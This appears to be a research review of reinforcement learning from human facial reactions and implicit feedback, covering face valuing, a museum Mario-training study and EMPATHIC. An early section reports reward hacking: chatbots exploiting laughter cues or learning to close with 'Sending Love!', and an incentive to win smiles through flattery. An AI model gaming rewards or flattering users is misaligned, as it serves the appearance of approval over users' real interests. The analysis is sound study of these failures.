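Facial reactions add less when the language model can interpret the transcript. With o3-mini, including descriptions of the listener's nonverbal behavior raised scores on seven of the nine criteria, each by less than four points, while positivity fell by two points. The descriptions also covered the voice, so the face alone may have contributed even less. The gains were larger on the emotional-support conversations, where the share of workers who would talk to the model again rose from 31% to 40%. However, both studies trained each model only once, and a second run might differ by as much as some of these gains. In both studies, the listeners were also reacting to another person rather than to the chatbot being trained.

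*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions, but did not use their facial expressions. Adding these signals to a text-based reward model raised its accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. Training eight language models on the resulting preferences nearly tripled the relative improvement in answer quality.

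### When the agent leaves the recorded examples

A predictor is most reliable on examples like those in its training data, but training the agent produces examples that differ from them. Suppose that, among the recorded sketches, cats with wider mouths got more smiles. The predictor may keep raising its estimate as the mouth widens, even when the drawing no longer looks like a cat. A live viewer would stop smiling and the agent would learn from that, but a frozen predictor is not updated with new reactions.

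Errors cause trouble even among ordinary sketches, because the agent searches for the highest prediction. Write the prediction as the true value plus an error:

$$\hat{v}(z) = v(z) + \varepsilon(z)$$

The more sketches an agent searches, the more it selects for the predictor's mistakes. For example, if 100 sketches all have a true value of 0.5 and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.75 on average. With 10,000 sketches, it will be about 0.89. The chosen sketch is worth 0.5 in both cases.

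Text-based rewards provide examples of such mistakes. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tested a model that predicts audience laughter as a reward for funny chatbots. Laughter cues in either speaker's messages could fool the model. Normalizing these cues blocked the tricks that the fix covered, but other expressions still worked. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a reply with a "Love" emoji. Optimizing too hard for this reward led to closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Even a perfect predictor would give an agent an incentive to produce smiles by any means, including flattery.

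All the systems that trained on predicted reactions limit how far the agent's behavior can move from its starting point. The sketch generator has its gate, the car combines the predicted smile with a policy copied from a human, and training penalizes the chatbots for departing from the original model. These limits reduce the chance of reaching examples where the predictor fails, but they don't make the predictor more accurate on those examples, and they also rule out improvements that require larger changes.

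People's reactions change too. Jaques and colleagues found that the more sketches someone had already viewed, the sadder their face tended to look (a correlation of 0.25) and the less they frowned in concentration (−0.16). Their predictor takes only the sketch as input, so it cannot distinguish the effect of a dull drawing from that of viewer fatigue. New recordings of people viewing the improved sketches would help with both problems. The researchers had such recordings from the 76 people in their first test, but used them only to evaluate the model.

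## Face valuing: learning what one user's expressions predict

An agent can learn what a user's expressions predict, as Broekens had suggested, instead of relying on a designer to decide which ones count as good. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, built such an agent. Its only reward is a penalty when the user presses a button, and it learns to predict these presses from the user's face. Veeriah's master's thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans* (Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah, 2017), describes the method at greater length and adds a second version of the algorithm.

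### The grip task

Someone with a powered prosthetic hand has to set it to the right grip for each object. This problem inspired the task, but the experiments took place entirely in simulation. On the screen, a solid box represents the object and an outline represents the agent's current grip. In the researchers' illustration, the correct grip is the one as wide as the box.

Each episode has one object and begins with the agent at a "grip-changing station", where it can choose any available grip or step toward the object. Once it has left the station, it can only step forward or back. A perfect episode takes 11 steps, one to choose the right grip and ten to reach and grasp the object. If the user presses the button, the agent receives a reward of −5 and can only move back until it reaches the station.

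The agent earns nothing for finishing and loses nothing by taking its time. With a discount factor of 1, the action value therefore has a simple meaning:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = -5 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{button presses before the episode ends}]$$

An action value of −10 means the agent expects two more button presses. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah calls this quantity user satisfaction, though it predicts complaints. An agent that waited at the station forever without being penalized would earn 0, the same as one that grasped the object immediately. The experiments measure speed, but speed affects the reward only if the user loses patience with a slow agent and presses the button.

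### The face as the agent's state

The agent's state comes from a webcam. Software finds 68 landmarks on the user's face, and the agent uses 23 of them, from the eyebrows and mouth. It normalizes their coordinates and converts them into yes-or-no features by tile coding, which lays a 10-by-10 grid over the range of positions and records which of the 100 squares contains the landmark. The agent uses four overlapping grids for each landmark, which gives 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 features. Only 92 of them are active at a time, one per grid for each landmark. A small movement of the mouth changes the active square in only some of the grids, so similar expressions share many features and the agent can apply what it learned from one expression to another.

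The agent observes only the user's face and a constant term. It has no information about the object, or even about its own current grip. Each state comes from a single video frame, and Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah acknowledges that these features cannot capture movement over time, such as a nod.

### How an expression acquires a value

The agent learns with Sarsa(λ), an extension of the SARSA algorithm in the robot Tega. It predicts the value of an action by adding up the weights of the features that are active for that face and action. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the list of these features and $w$ the list of weights, the prediction is $w^\top\psi(s,a)$. After each step, the agent makes three calculations:

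$$\delta = r + \gamma\,w^\top\psi(s',a') - w^\top\psi(s,a)$$

$$e \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\,e + \psi(s,a)$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,e$$

The error $\delta$ compares the old prediction with the reward plus the prediction for the next step. The eligibility trace $e$ records which features were active recently, and its entries shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. The last line corrects each weight in proportion to its trace. A press therefore changes the weights for the expressions and actions that came before it, usually most for the most recent ones. This is how the method assigns credit, and unlike TAMER, it assumes no minimum delay.

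In a simplified example, suppose each expression counts as one feature, all weights start at 0, $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The user looks neutral as the agent picks grip 3, which is wrong. The user then frowns while the agent takes two steps forward, and the user presses the button on the second step. The error at that step is −5.

| Face and action | Times it occurred | Trace at the press | New weight |
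|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face, choose grip 3 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Frown, step forward | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The next time the user frowns at the station, stepping forward has a predicted value of −1.5 and every grip has a predicted value of 0, so the agent chooses a grip. If the user looks neutral, the agent will prefer any other grip to grip 3, which now has a slightly lower value.

Low values can also spread without another button press. In a later episode, the agent starts with the right grip by chance and the user smiles, but the agent switches to grip 2. The user frowns, and the agent then steps forward, which is one of its occasional random moves. The traces started again from 0 in this episode, and the error for the switch is 0 + (−1.5) − 0 = −1.5, which lowers the weight for choosing grip 2 during a smile to −0.3. The agent has started to learn that changing grips while the user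 smiles is a bad idea, although the user has not pressed the button in this episode. Stepping forward during a smile still has a value of 0.

In face valuing, the reward $r$ comes from the button, and the face enters only through the features $\psi$. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a study of predicting trainers' keypresses from their faces, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) incorrectly write that face valuing maps the user's pleasure or displeasure "to predefined numeric values". If the user in the example had smiled at the wrong grip and frowned in concentration at the right one, the two expressions would have swapped weights and the agent would have learned to advance on a frown. Such an agent could handle an owner who laughs whenever the robot throws away a coffee mug, as long as the owner also presses the button. Cui and colleagues describe face valuing more accurately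 as learning a value function from faces and actions, with the user's presses as supervision.

(The thesis has a similar gap in the other direction. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah writes that he knows of no work that used body language as a reward, ten years after Broekens had rewarded a simulated robot with smiles.)

The designer sets the penalty for a press, which is −5 in the preprint and −1 in the thesis, but its size hardly matters. If all weights start at 0, the smaller penalty divides every weight by five and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

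The length of a time step is a more important difference. Veeriah and colleagues used steps of 0.1 seconds, so a perfect episode would last 1.1 seconds. The thesis uses steps of 0.3 seconds, so a perfect episode lasts 3.3 seconds. If people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, as Knox and Stone assumed, the face the faster agent observes can only reflect what it did two or more steps earlier. The agent can compensate by choosing the same grip several times in a row, which gives the user time to react.

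### Results with one user and with five

All the data in the preprint came from one well-trained user. Veeriah and colleagues asked this person to be as expressive as possible and to show pleasure or displeasure with simple expressions that were easy to repeat and tell apart. They also asked the user to press the button whenever the agent did something unwanted. The user was therefore a trainer, and the expressions were explicit feedback, like the button presses.

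The researchers compared the face-valuing agent with a second Sarsa(λ) agent that used the same button but had no access to the user's face. Its state consisted of ID numbers for the object and the current grip. The user didn't know which agent was running, although the face-valuing agent might have been easy to recognize if it changed its grip when the user frowned.

The first experiment covered nine settings, combining two, four or eight objects with two, four or eight grips. Each run lasted 15 episodes, and the results are averages over five runs. The face-valuing agent adapted faster in most settings and needed fewer presses in the difficult ones. With only two grips, the button-only agent did better, because a few presses were enough to teach it the correct combinations. The thesis covers the same nine settings with the longer time step, and Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah reports fewer presses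 for the face-valuing agent, with no exception for two grips.

The short runs put the button-only agent at a disadvantage when there are many objects. In 15 episodes, each object comes up seven or eight times if there are two objects, but only about twice if there are eight, so the agent barely learns the right grip for an object before the run ends. In a longer run it could learn every combination and then work without any help, whereas the face-valuing agent would still need to see the user's face for each grasp.

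The second experiment removed repetition by using a new object in every episode. The agents had five grips. Over 15 episodes, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times for the face-valuing agent, 78% fewer than the 623.6 times for the button-only agent. The face-valuing agent also took fewer time steps. In the thesis, a paired t-test on the two agents' performance in this experiment gave p = 0.0002. All five runs used the same person, so they show that the difference is repeatable for that person but not whether it holds for anyone else.

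The thesis adds some evidence on other people, using an actor-critic version of the algorithm. This version splits the agent into two parts. The critic learns a state value $V(s)$ from the face, which forecasts the presses to come whatever the next action is. The actor chooses the actions, and its only input is the critic's estimate. Both parts learn from the critic's error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

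If an action leads to a better face than the critic predicted, $\delta$ is positive and the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again at that level of $V(s)$. The critic needs only one set of 9,201 weights, including the constant term. The Sarsa version learns separate weights for every action, so with five grips and two movements it has about 64,000.

In tests on new objects, this version of the face-valuing agent finished the 15 episodes faster than the button-only agent, both with one experienced user (p = 0.005) and with five people who had never used the system (p = 0.02). The result with newcomers is the best evidence that face valuing doesn't depend on one practiced user's expressions. However, it covers only the time taken, and five people is a very small sample.

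According to Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah, the actor in the actor-critic version essentially learns a simple rule: choose one action when the critic's estimate is below a threshold and other actions when it is above. He considers this adequate for binary choices and for some tasks such as navigation. A single number can indicate that the current grip is wrong but not which of the others to try. He separated the critic so that another machine, perhaps in a car or a prosthetic arm, could reuse what the critic had learned about a person's face. The experiment tested reuse only for new objects within the grip task.

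### A weak baseline

The result with new objects is less impressive than it looks because the button-only agent identifies each object by number. When object 12 first appears, nothing the agent learned about objects 1 to 11 helps it choose a grip, even if object 12 is the same width as object 3. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah acknowledges that this agent can solve the task only by trial and error.

The task would have been much easier for an agent that could measure the object. In the researchers' illustration, the correct grip is as wide as the object. If that rule also held in the second experiment, the five grips would allow only five widths, however many new objects appeared. A button-only agent that observed the width could have learned the right grip for each one and reused it. The comparison shows that seeing a user's face helps an agent more than seeing an arbitrary number, but it doesn't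 show that the face helps more than measuring the object.

Trial and error should also have needed far fewer than 623.6 presses. Suppose each object has one correct grip, equally likely to be any of the five, and the user presses once for each wrong attempt and at no other time. An agent that tries the grips in turn, remembering which ones it has tried on the current object, makes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 errors with equal probability. That averages 2 errors per object, or about 30 presses over 15 episodes. An agent with no memory, which picks a grip at random for every attempt, succeeds one time in five, so it averages 4 errors per object, or 60 presses in total.

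| Method | Presses per object | Presses in 15 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Try each grip in turn (calculated) | 2 | 30 |
| Pick a grip at random each time (calculated) | 4 | 60 |
| Face valuing (measured) | 9.2 | 137.4 |
| Button-only agent (measured) | 41.6 | 623.6 |

The calculated figures are idealized, because a real user may also press when the agent dawdles or moves back and forth. The preprint does not break the presses down by cause. Even so, the button-only agent needed about ten times as many presses as random guessing would under these assumptions, so the difficulty of the task cannot alone explain its poor performance.

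One likely cause is that the agent stores separate weights for the grip and the object, and predicts the value of stepping forward by adding them to a constant. This sum can't represent that grip A suits object 1 and grip B suits object 2. Whatever the weights, the predictions for these two correct pairs add up to the same total as those for the two wrong pairs (A with 2 and B with 1), so the agent can't give both correct pairs 0 and both wrong ones −5. A press for the wrong grip also lowers the predicted value of stepping forward with that grip in later episodes, when it may be the right one.

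The face-valuing agent also used more than four times as many presses as trying each grip in turn, and it needed a camera. But nobody programmed it to search through the grips, and it had to learn what the user's expressions meant during the same 15 episodes. Once it has learned that, it might need no presses for a new object, while trying the grips in turn will still take 2 on average. If all 137.4 presses went into learning the expressions, the two methods would have used the same total number of presses after about 69 objects. This is the most favorable case for face valuing, and the published totals don't show how many presses came early and how many came late.

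### A reward or a command?

Veeriah and colleagues present the face as a source of value, in contrast to systems in which particular expressions control a machine directly. The thesis gives the example of a wheelchair that drives in a certain direction when its user makes a certain face. The designer of such a wheelchair chooses which face goes with each direction, and the user has to remember them.

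But the learned behavior looks much like control, with one expression meaning "change" and another meaning "go". Veeriah and colleagues report that the agent kept switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" expression, and only then moved toward the object.

The thesis takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse that also learned from people's reactions. His owner showed him to the public in Germany from 1891, and he appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People tensed up as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah argues that his agent goes further than Hans because it learns how satisfied the user is, rather than just when to stop.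 Apart from lucky guesses, though, the agent can succeed on a new object in the grip task only if the user knows the right grip and the camera captures the user's face.

The difference between the two uses of a face is clearer when the user leaves. A TAMER agent keeps the policy that its trainer's keypresses taught it, because its model connects the feedback to states of the task. The face-valuing agent has not learned which grip goes with which object, since it never observed either, so without a face to watch it can only guess. While the user is present, a change of expression alters its behavior immediately, before any weights have changed. The face serves as a command whose meaning the agent has learned from the user's presses, which serve as rewards throughout.

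The user of a prosthesis may want to give commands. They know which grip they need for a cup, and if the agent learns their own code, they don't have to memorize someone else's. Face valuing should then be compared with other ways of giving the same command, such as a second button for "go". Counting only button presses leaves out the expression the user had to make whenever the agent tried a new grip, and Broekens pointed out that deliberate expressions are tiring. The thesis's subtitle, "Learning From People Without Their Really Trying", is hard to reconcile with asking a user to be as expressive as possible.

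The learned values could also serve as a reward in a stricter sense. A second policy could observe the object and the grip and learn which combinations lead to a high estimate from the critic. It would then retain what the user had taught it and could eventually stop monitoring the user's face. The actor in the thesis cannot retain this knowledge because it observes only the critic's estimate.

### Replacing the face with a thumb

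A follow-up, *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019), used hand gestures instead of facial expressions in a similar grip task with a simulated robot arm. Software used a hand-tracking sensor to measure the rotation of the user's right hand, and coded thumbs up as 1 and everything else as −1, so there was no neutral gesture. The agent received this value as part of its state, not as a reward, and had to learn what it meant. Its only reward was a penalty when the user pressed the space bar.

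The experiment used two object sizes and four grips, and each of three Sarsa agents had three runs of 15 episodes. All the agents observed the size of their current grip. One also observed the thumb, another also observed the size of the object, and the third had no further information. A user gave feedback without being told which agent was running.

The agent that knew the object's size took the fewest steps. The agent that observed the thumb took fewer steps than the agent with no further information in only two of the three runs. But it needed about half as many presses as that agent, and about as many as the agent that knew the object's size. With three runs per agent, these differences are at most suggestive.

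Alonso therefore included the baseline that face valuing lacked, an agent that knows the object's size, and most of the advantage disappeared. The agent that saw the user's thumb gesture did about as well as this baseline when measured by presses, and worse when measured by steps. Alonso points out that the agent that knows the size can also work without human input once it has learned the user's preferences, while the other agent still needs the gesture. He uses gestures anyway because a real prosthesis may be unable to measure the object it is about to pick up. Veeriah Jeya Veeraiah describes his approach as adding body language to the existing state, but his face-valuing agents observed the face instead of the object. None of these experiments included an agent that observed both.

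## Predicting trainers' button presses from their faces

Each keypress from a TAMER trainer can also label the trainer's face at that moment. With enough of these labels, a model can learn to estimate the press from the face, and the agent can learn from the estimates instead of the presses. In face valuing, the model learned from one user's expressions and presses. Li and colleagues pooled data from several hundred people and tested whether a model trained on some people's faces also worked on other people's.

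The study took place at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of the game Super Mario Bros. The agents learned only from keypresses during the sessions. The researchers thought it too difficult to interpret expressions accurately and in real time outside a laboratory, so they filmed the trainers and analyzed their faces afterward.

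### Training Mario in a museum

The visitors were between 6 and 72 years old. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) count 352 children and 209 adults in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier account of the same experiment. Up to four people, usually relatives or friends, trained their own agents in the same room, facing away from each other. They had 15 minutes, with no practice round because the researchers worried that practice would leave them tired of making expressions.

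In the game, Mario runs to the right past monsters and pits. Finishing a level adds 100 points to the score, collecting a coin or killing a monster adds 1, dying subtracts 10, and each time step subtracts 0.01. The researchers used this score only to evaluate the agents, not to train them. At each step, an agent chose one of 12 combinations of direction, jumping and sprinting. In a trial of the setup, the study's first author trained agents that averaged 120 points on the easiest level after 12 games. An agent that learned from the game's score with SARSA had needed about 500 games to do as well.

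The experiment had four conditions, which combined two kinds of instruction with the presence or absence of a leaderboard:

| Instruction to trainers | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Use the keys | Control (109 people) | Competitive (135 people) |
| Use the keys and matching facial expressions | Facial expression (100 people) | Competitive facial expression (154 people) |

In the two facial expression conditions, the researchers told trainers that happy and sad faces would also train the agent, and asked them to make the appropriate face as they pressed a key. The leaderboard showed the first name, latest score and rank of everyone training in the group. The table covers the 498 people whose data the researchers kept. Most of the 63 they dropped had misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and pressed keys at random, or interrupted their relatives.

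Li and colleagues expected that competition would lead to better agents, and that the instruction about faces would distract trainers and lead to worse ones. The instruction did not reduce the number of keypresses. Competition slightly increased the number of keypresses among trainers who used only the keys (p = 0.05, effect size 0.10 out of a maximum of 1).

The evidence about the agents is less consistent. In the 2015 account, no two conditions differed significantly in final score. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) analyzed several factors together and found that competition improved learning (p = 0.035). It also found that the instruction about faces hurt training by female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008). Dividing participants by age and gender allows many comparisons, so this last result would need to be replicated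 before anyone relied on it.

### Why trainers press less

The study uses faces because trainers stop pressing keys. In all four conditions, the number of steps with feedback rose early in the session and then fell sharply, as it had in earlier TAMER studies. If people keep reacting after they stop pressing, a camera might recover feedback that the keys miss.

Trainers who stop giving feedback because they are tired still have opinions about the agent to recover, but those who stop because they are satisfied may have nothing left to correct. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Teach Agents*, expected trainers to cut back sharply "once the agent appeared to be doing reasonably well". They compared people who knew they were teaching with people who thought they were critiquing a recording, and found no difference in how often the two groups gave feedback. This suggests that knowing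 the agent can learn doesn't by itself make people give less feedback, but it doesn't separate fatigue from satisfaction, since both groups watched the agent improve.

People adjust their feedback to what they expect of the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, moderately well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. Workers gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of that route, the average was 9.8 among those who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen a moderately good one, and −10.8 among those who had seen a perfect one.

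MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action is its usual behavior and the advantage is 0. A trainer who judges this way therefore stops praising the agent once it has learned the task. Such a trainer's face might also become neutral, in which case there would be little feedback to recover from video.

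More feedback does not always produce a better agent. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes a Tetris study with 51 people in which some trainers saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. They gave 390% more feedback than trainers without the graph, and their feedback declined more slowly. Yet their agents cleared an average of 645 lines per game, against 927 without the graph. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the extra feedback helped. The trainers may have concentrated on lowering the displayed uncertainty instead of improving the agent's play. Knox and colleagues found something similar with agents programmed to play worse when feedback became rare. This seemed to draw more feedback from the more successful trainers, but the agents learned no better.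 To improve an agent, extra feedback from a camera would therefore have to be informative.

### From a two-second clip to a sign

The predictor takes a video clip running from one second before a keypress to one second after it. Li and colleagues chose two seconds partly because most expressions of felt emotion last between half a second and four seconds. Software stretches each image so that the eyes, mouth and other landmarks fall in the same places for everyone, which removes most of the differences in head position and face shape. It then converts the image to grayscale.

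Two neural networks, trained together, process the clip. A convolutional network, which detects visual patterns such as edges and creases, reduces each frame to 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network then processes the frames in order and carries information from one to the next, so it can respond to how an expression develops. Together, the networks predict either a positive or a negative press. They receive no information about the game.

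The researchers divided the people into five groups, trained the networks on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The test was subject-independent, meaning that nobody's clips appeared in both training and testing. It covered 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative presses, or roughly 400 per person.

The table gives the percentage of presses that the networks classified correctly. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common sign in each condition.

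| Condition | Positive presses | Negative presses | All presses | Always guess the commoner sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 69 | 66 | 50 |
| Facial expression | 65 | 73 | 70 | 58 |
| Competitive | 75 | 70 | 73 | 52 |
| Competitive facial expression | 79 | 75 | 78 | 58 |

Prediction accuracy across all button presses ranged from 66% to 78%. Li and colleagues describe it as 62% to 79%, but those figures are for positive presses only. Every condition beat random guessing by a wide margin (p < 0.001).

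The random baseline predicted positive presses at the rate they occurred in the training data and was 50% or 51% accurate. Always guessing the more common sign is a harder baseline to beat when the signs are unevenly split. By that standard, the instruction about faces didn't help on its own, since the networks were 12 points above the baseline with it and 16 points above without it. Averaging the accuracies for positive and negative presses gives a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the split. This average rises from 65.5% in the control condition to 69% with the instruction, 72.5% with competition and 77% with both, so the instruction added about 4 points and competition 7 or 8.

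### Why instruction and competition raised accuracy

The most likely explanation is that people's faces moved more. To measure this, Li and colleagues tracked 512 facial landmarks through about 130 hours of video, after excluding 31 people who had covered their faces, talked or chewed gum. They then calculated how much each landmark's position varied in the two seconds around each button press.

The instruction to be expressive increased movement around the mouth among trainers without a leaderboard, and in the mouth, upper cheeks and forehead among those with one. Competition alone increased movement over almost the whole face. The only significant difference between competition alone and the instruction alone was around the eyebrows, which moved more with competition.

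The instruction gave trainers a reason to exaggerate their expressions and to match them to the key they pressed. Both make classification easier, since a broad, deliberate smile at the moment of a positive press is a much clearer signal than a slight twitch of the mouth. But they also turn facial expressions into explicit feedback. The 78% accuracy comes from trainers who had been asked to express their judgment through both key presses and facial expressions. The control condition, where accuracy was 66%, is a better guide to unprompted expressions.

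Competition may have worked differently, by giving people something to care about. A trainer whose agent has just overtaken a brother's agent will probably smile more than one whose agent has just jumped over a pit. These smiles help the predictor if whatever causes them also makes the trainer press the positive key. They would hurt it if people smiled at a rival's bad luck while their own agent was doing something wrong. The amount of facial movement can't show which happened, because it doesn't distinguish smiles from frowns or reveal what caused them.

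The amount of training data may also have contributed. The random guesser's ratio of positive to negative presses differs between conditions, which suggests that the researchers trained a separate predictor for each condition. If so, the predictors for the two competitive conditions had data from 135 and 154 people, while the other two had data from 109 and 100. Training every predictor on the same number of people would have shown how much the amount of data mattered.

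### Replaying the training sessions

To find out whether these predictions were good enough to train an agent, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions. A new agent went through everything that the original agent had observed and done, in the same order, and learned from one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Original keypresses**, with the strength they had after TAMER's credit assignment.
- **Binary keypresses**, which keep the sign of the feedback and discard its strength.
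- **Predicted feedback**, a positive or negative sign estimated from the trainer's face at the moment of the press.
- **Random feedback**, with each sign equally likely.

Every 200 steps, the researchers saved the agent's policy and tested it on 20 games. The binary keypresses are what a perfect predictor would output, so the agent's performance when learning from them is the upper limit for learning from predicted signs.

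In the competitive facial expression condition, agents that learned from predicted feedback scored around 10, compared with around 20 for those that learned from binary keypresses. In the other three conditions, predicted feedback was only a little better than random feedback. Li and colleagues conclude that learning from faces alone is possible, but that performance was modest.

The scores are easier to judge when converted to levels finished. A game ends when Mario dies, which loses 10 points. Ignoring coins, monsters and the small time penalty, the agents trained on faces finished roughly 0.2 levels per game, for a score of about 10. With perfect predictions, they would have finished roughly 0.3, for a score of about 20.

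With all four kinds of feedback, performance rose quickly and later fell. Li and colleagues noticed that trainers began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which is enough to finish a level. Some then taught harder skills, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points and requires Mario to stop or turn back. Agents that learned from the original keypresses recovered from the drop, while agents that learned from binary keypresses did not.

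The strength of the feedback therefore matters as well as its sign. In TAMER, several quick key presses add up to a stronger signal, so a trainer can press three times to mark an action as particularly good. Binary feedback records both one press and three as +1, so even a perfectly accurate binary predictor can't recover the difference. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a number instead of a sign, which would require trainers' faces to show how strongly they approve.

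### What wrong labels cost the agent

The small robot car's expression classifier, with its 15% error rate, kept 0.70 of the signal on average. The same arithmetic applies to the Mario predictor. If it gets a proportion $p$ of the signs right, with errors that are independent and equally common for both signs, the average label for a good action is

$$p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

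For a bad action, the average signal is $-(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the prediction accuracy. Its magnitude is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.24 at 62%, and 0.58 at 79%.

As with the car, such errors leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a similar result for classifiers. If both kinds of label are equally likely to be wrong, correcting for the errors only rescales and shifts the usual count of mistakes, so the best classifier stays the same.

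The Mario predictor's error rate differed between positive and negative feedback, so the averages for good and bad actions must each be calculated from the accuracy table.

| Condition | Average label, good action | Average label, bad action | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.24 | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Facial expression | 0.30 | −0.46 | 0.38 |
| Competitive | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
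| Competitive facial expression | 0.58 | −0.50 | 0.54 |

The last column is the fraction of the original signal that remains, which equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) divides by the same quantity when correcting a classifier's training for unequal errors.

Unequal errors also shift the labels up or down. If trainers in the control condition praise an action 60% of the time and punish it 40% of the time, its true average is +0.2, but its predicted labels average 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.38, or about −0.01. If untried actions count as 0, the agent will slightly prefer them to this action, even though trainers mostly liked it. A designer who knows the error rates can correct this shift by adding a constant to every label.

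However, no constant can remove the noise. If the agent judged an action by the majority of its labels, seven labels would make it right 96% of the time at 79% label accuracy, but at 62% it would need about 45 labels to be right 95% of the time. A trainer's 400 or so presses had to cover 12 combinations of movements in many different situations. The agent could share some feedback between similar situations, but many of its choices would still have been based on only a few labels. This may be why a moderate rise in accuracy made a visible difference within a 15-minute session.

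Extra presses add less information than the calculation assumes when the predictor's errors come in runs. Two presses half a second apart produce clips that share a second and a half of video, so a predictor that gets one clip wrong will probably get the other wrong too. If the predictor works poorly on a particular face, it may make errors throughout the session.

The predictor may also have gained some of its accuracy by recognizing which trainers were generally unhappy. Some trainers use the negative key much more than others, and they may look unhappy throughout. A predictor could classify many of their presses correctly from this alone, without distinguishing one press from another. That would be of little use to an agent, which has to learn which of its actions the trainer liked. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy within each person's session, so we can't tell how much this contributed.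 It could help explain why 73% accuracy in the competitive condition produced agents barely better than those trained on random labels.

### The moments without a keypress

The predictor received only clips from moments when a trainer pressed a key. The study therefore does not show that faces can provide feedback between presses, which was the reason for using them. Li and colleagues list this as an open question.

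Those gaps pose a harder problem. In the replay, the keypress shows that the trainer has an opinion, and the face is used only to predict whether it is positive or negative. Without a press, a system also has to recognize when the trainer has no opinion. This predictor can't do that, so it would return a positive or a negative even for a clip of someone reading the leaderboard or glancing at a sister. Expressions might also be weaker in the gaps, particularly in the conditions where the researchers had asked trainers to make a face whenever they pressed a key. Testing this would require another source of labels for the silent periods, such as asking trainers to rate them afterward from a recording.

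The replay also fixed the agent's actions in advance. They came from agents that had learned from real keypresses, so an agent learning from predicted feedback encountered situations that a better-taught agent had reached. If a false label made the learning agent prefer running into a pit, the recording still continued. In a live session, Mario would have died, and the agent would have gathered its next feedback back at the start of the level.

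A live trainer could also have improved the result. Someone who sees Mario jump into the same pit three times is likely to frown harder, which might give the predictor a clearer signal. The recorded trainers could not respond to these mistakes because they were reacting to a different agent. Li and colleagues considered a live experiment too expensive while many problems remained, including smiles that have nothing to do with the agent.

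## Training a reaction-to-reward mapping on paid observers

The Mario predictor needed a keypress to label every clip of a face. If an experimenter instead pays observers according to how well an agent does, each event has a known value to them, and no keypresses are needed. Cui and colleagues based EMPATHIC (Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues) on this idea. Its first stage trains a reaction mapping, a function from facial reactions to rewards, on paid observers. The second stage uses the mapping to judge the behavior of an agent that has little or no programmed reward to learn from.

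### A reward function hidden in the person

Cui and colleagues call the general problem learning from implicit human feedback. They keep the states, actions and discount factor of an ordinary reinforcement learning task, along with the probabilities of its starting states and of each next state. In place of the programmed reward function, they put three new elements. $R^{\mathcal H}$ is the reward function of the human $\mathcal H$, which the agent never observes. $X^{\mathcal H}$ contains everything the agent might observe of the person, such as video frames of a face. These observations don't have to arrive in step with the agent's actions. Finally, $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation $x$, given what the agent has done and what the person wants:

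$$\Xi(x \mid s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, R^{\mathcal H})$$

The agent has to maximize the expected return under $R^{\mathcal H}$ while observing only $x$. This problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model for agents that can't observe the full state of the world. The difference is that the hidden part is the reward function.

Learning a reward from facial reactions requires other information about either what the observer wants or what their expressions mean. Suppose an observer smiles whenever a taxi picks up a passenger and frowns whenever it hits a parked car. The observer may want the taxi to pick up passengers and smile when pleased, or may want it to crash and smile when frustrated. Both explanations fit the video equally well, but the taxi should behave in opposite ways depending on which is true.

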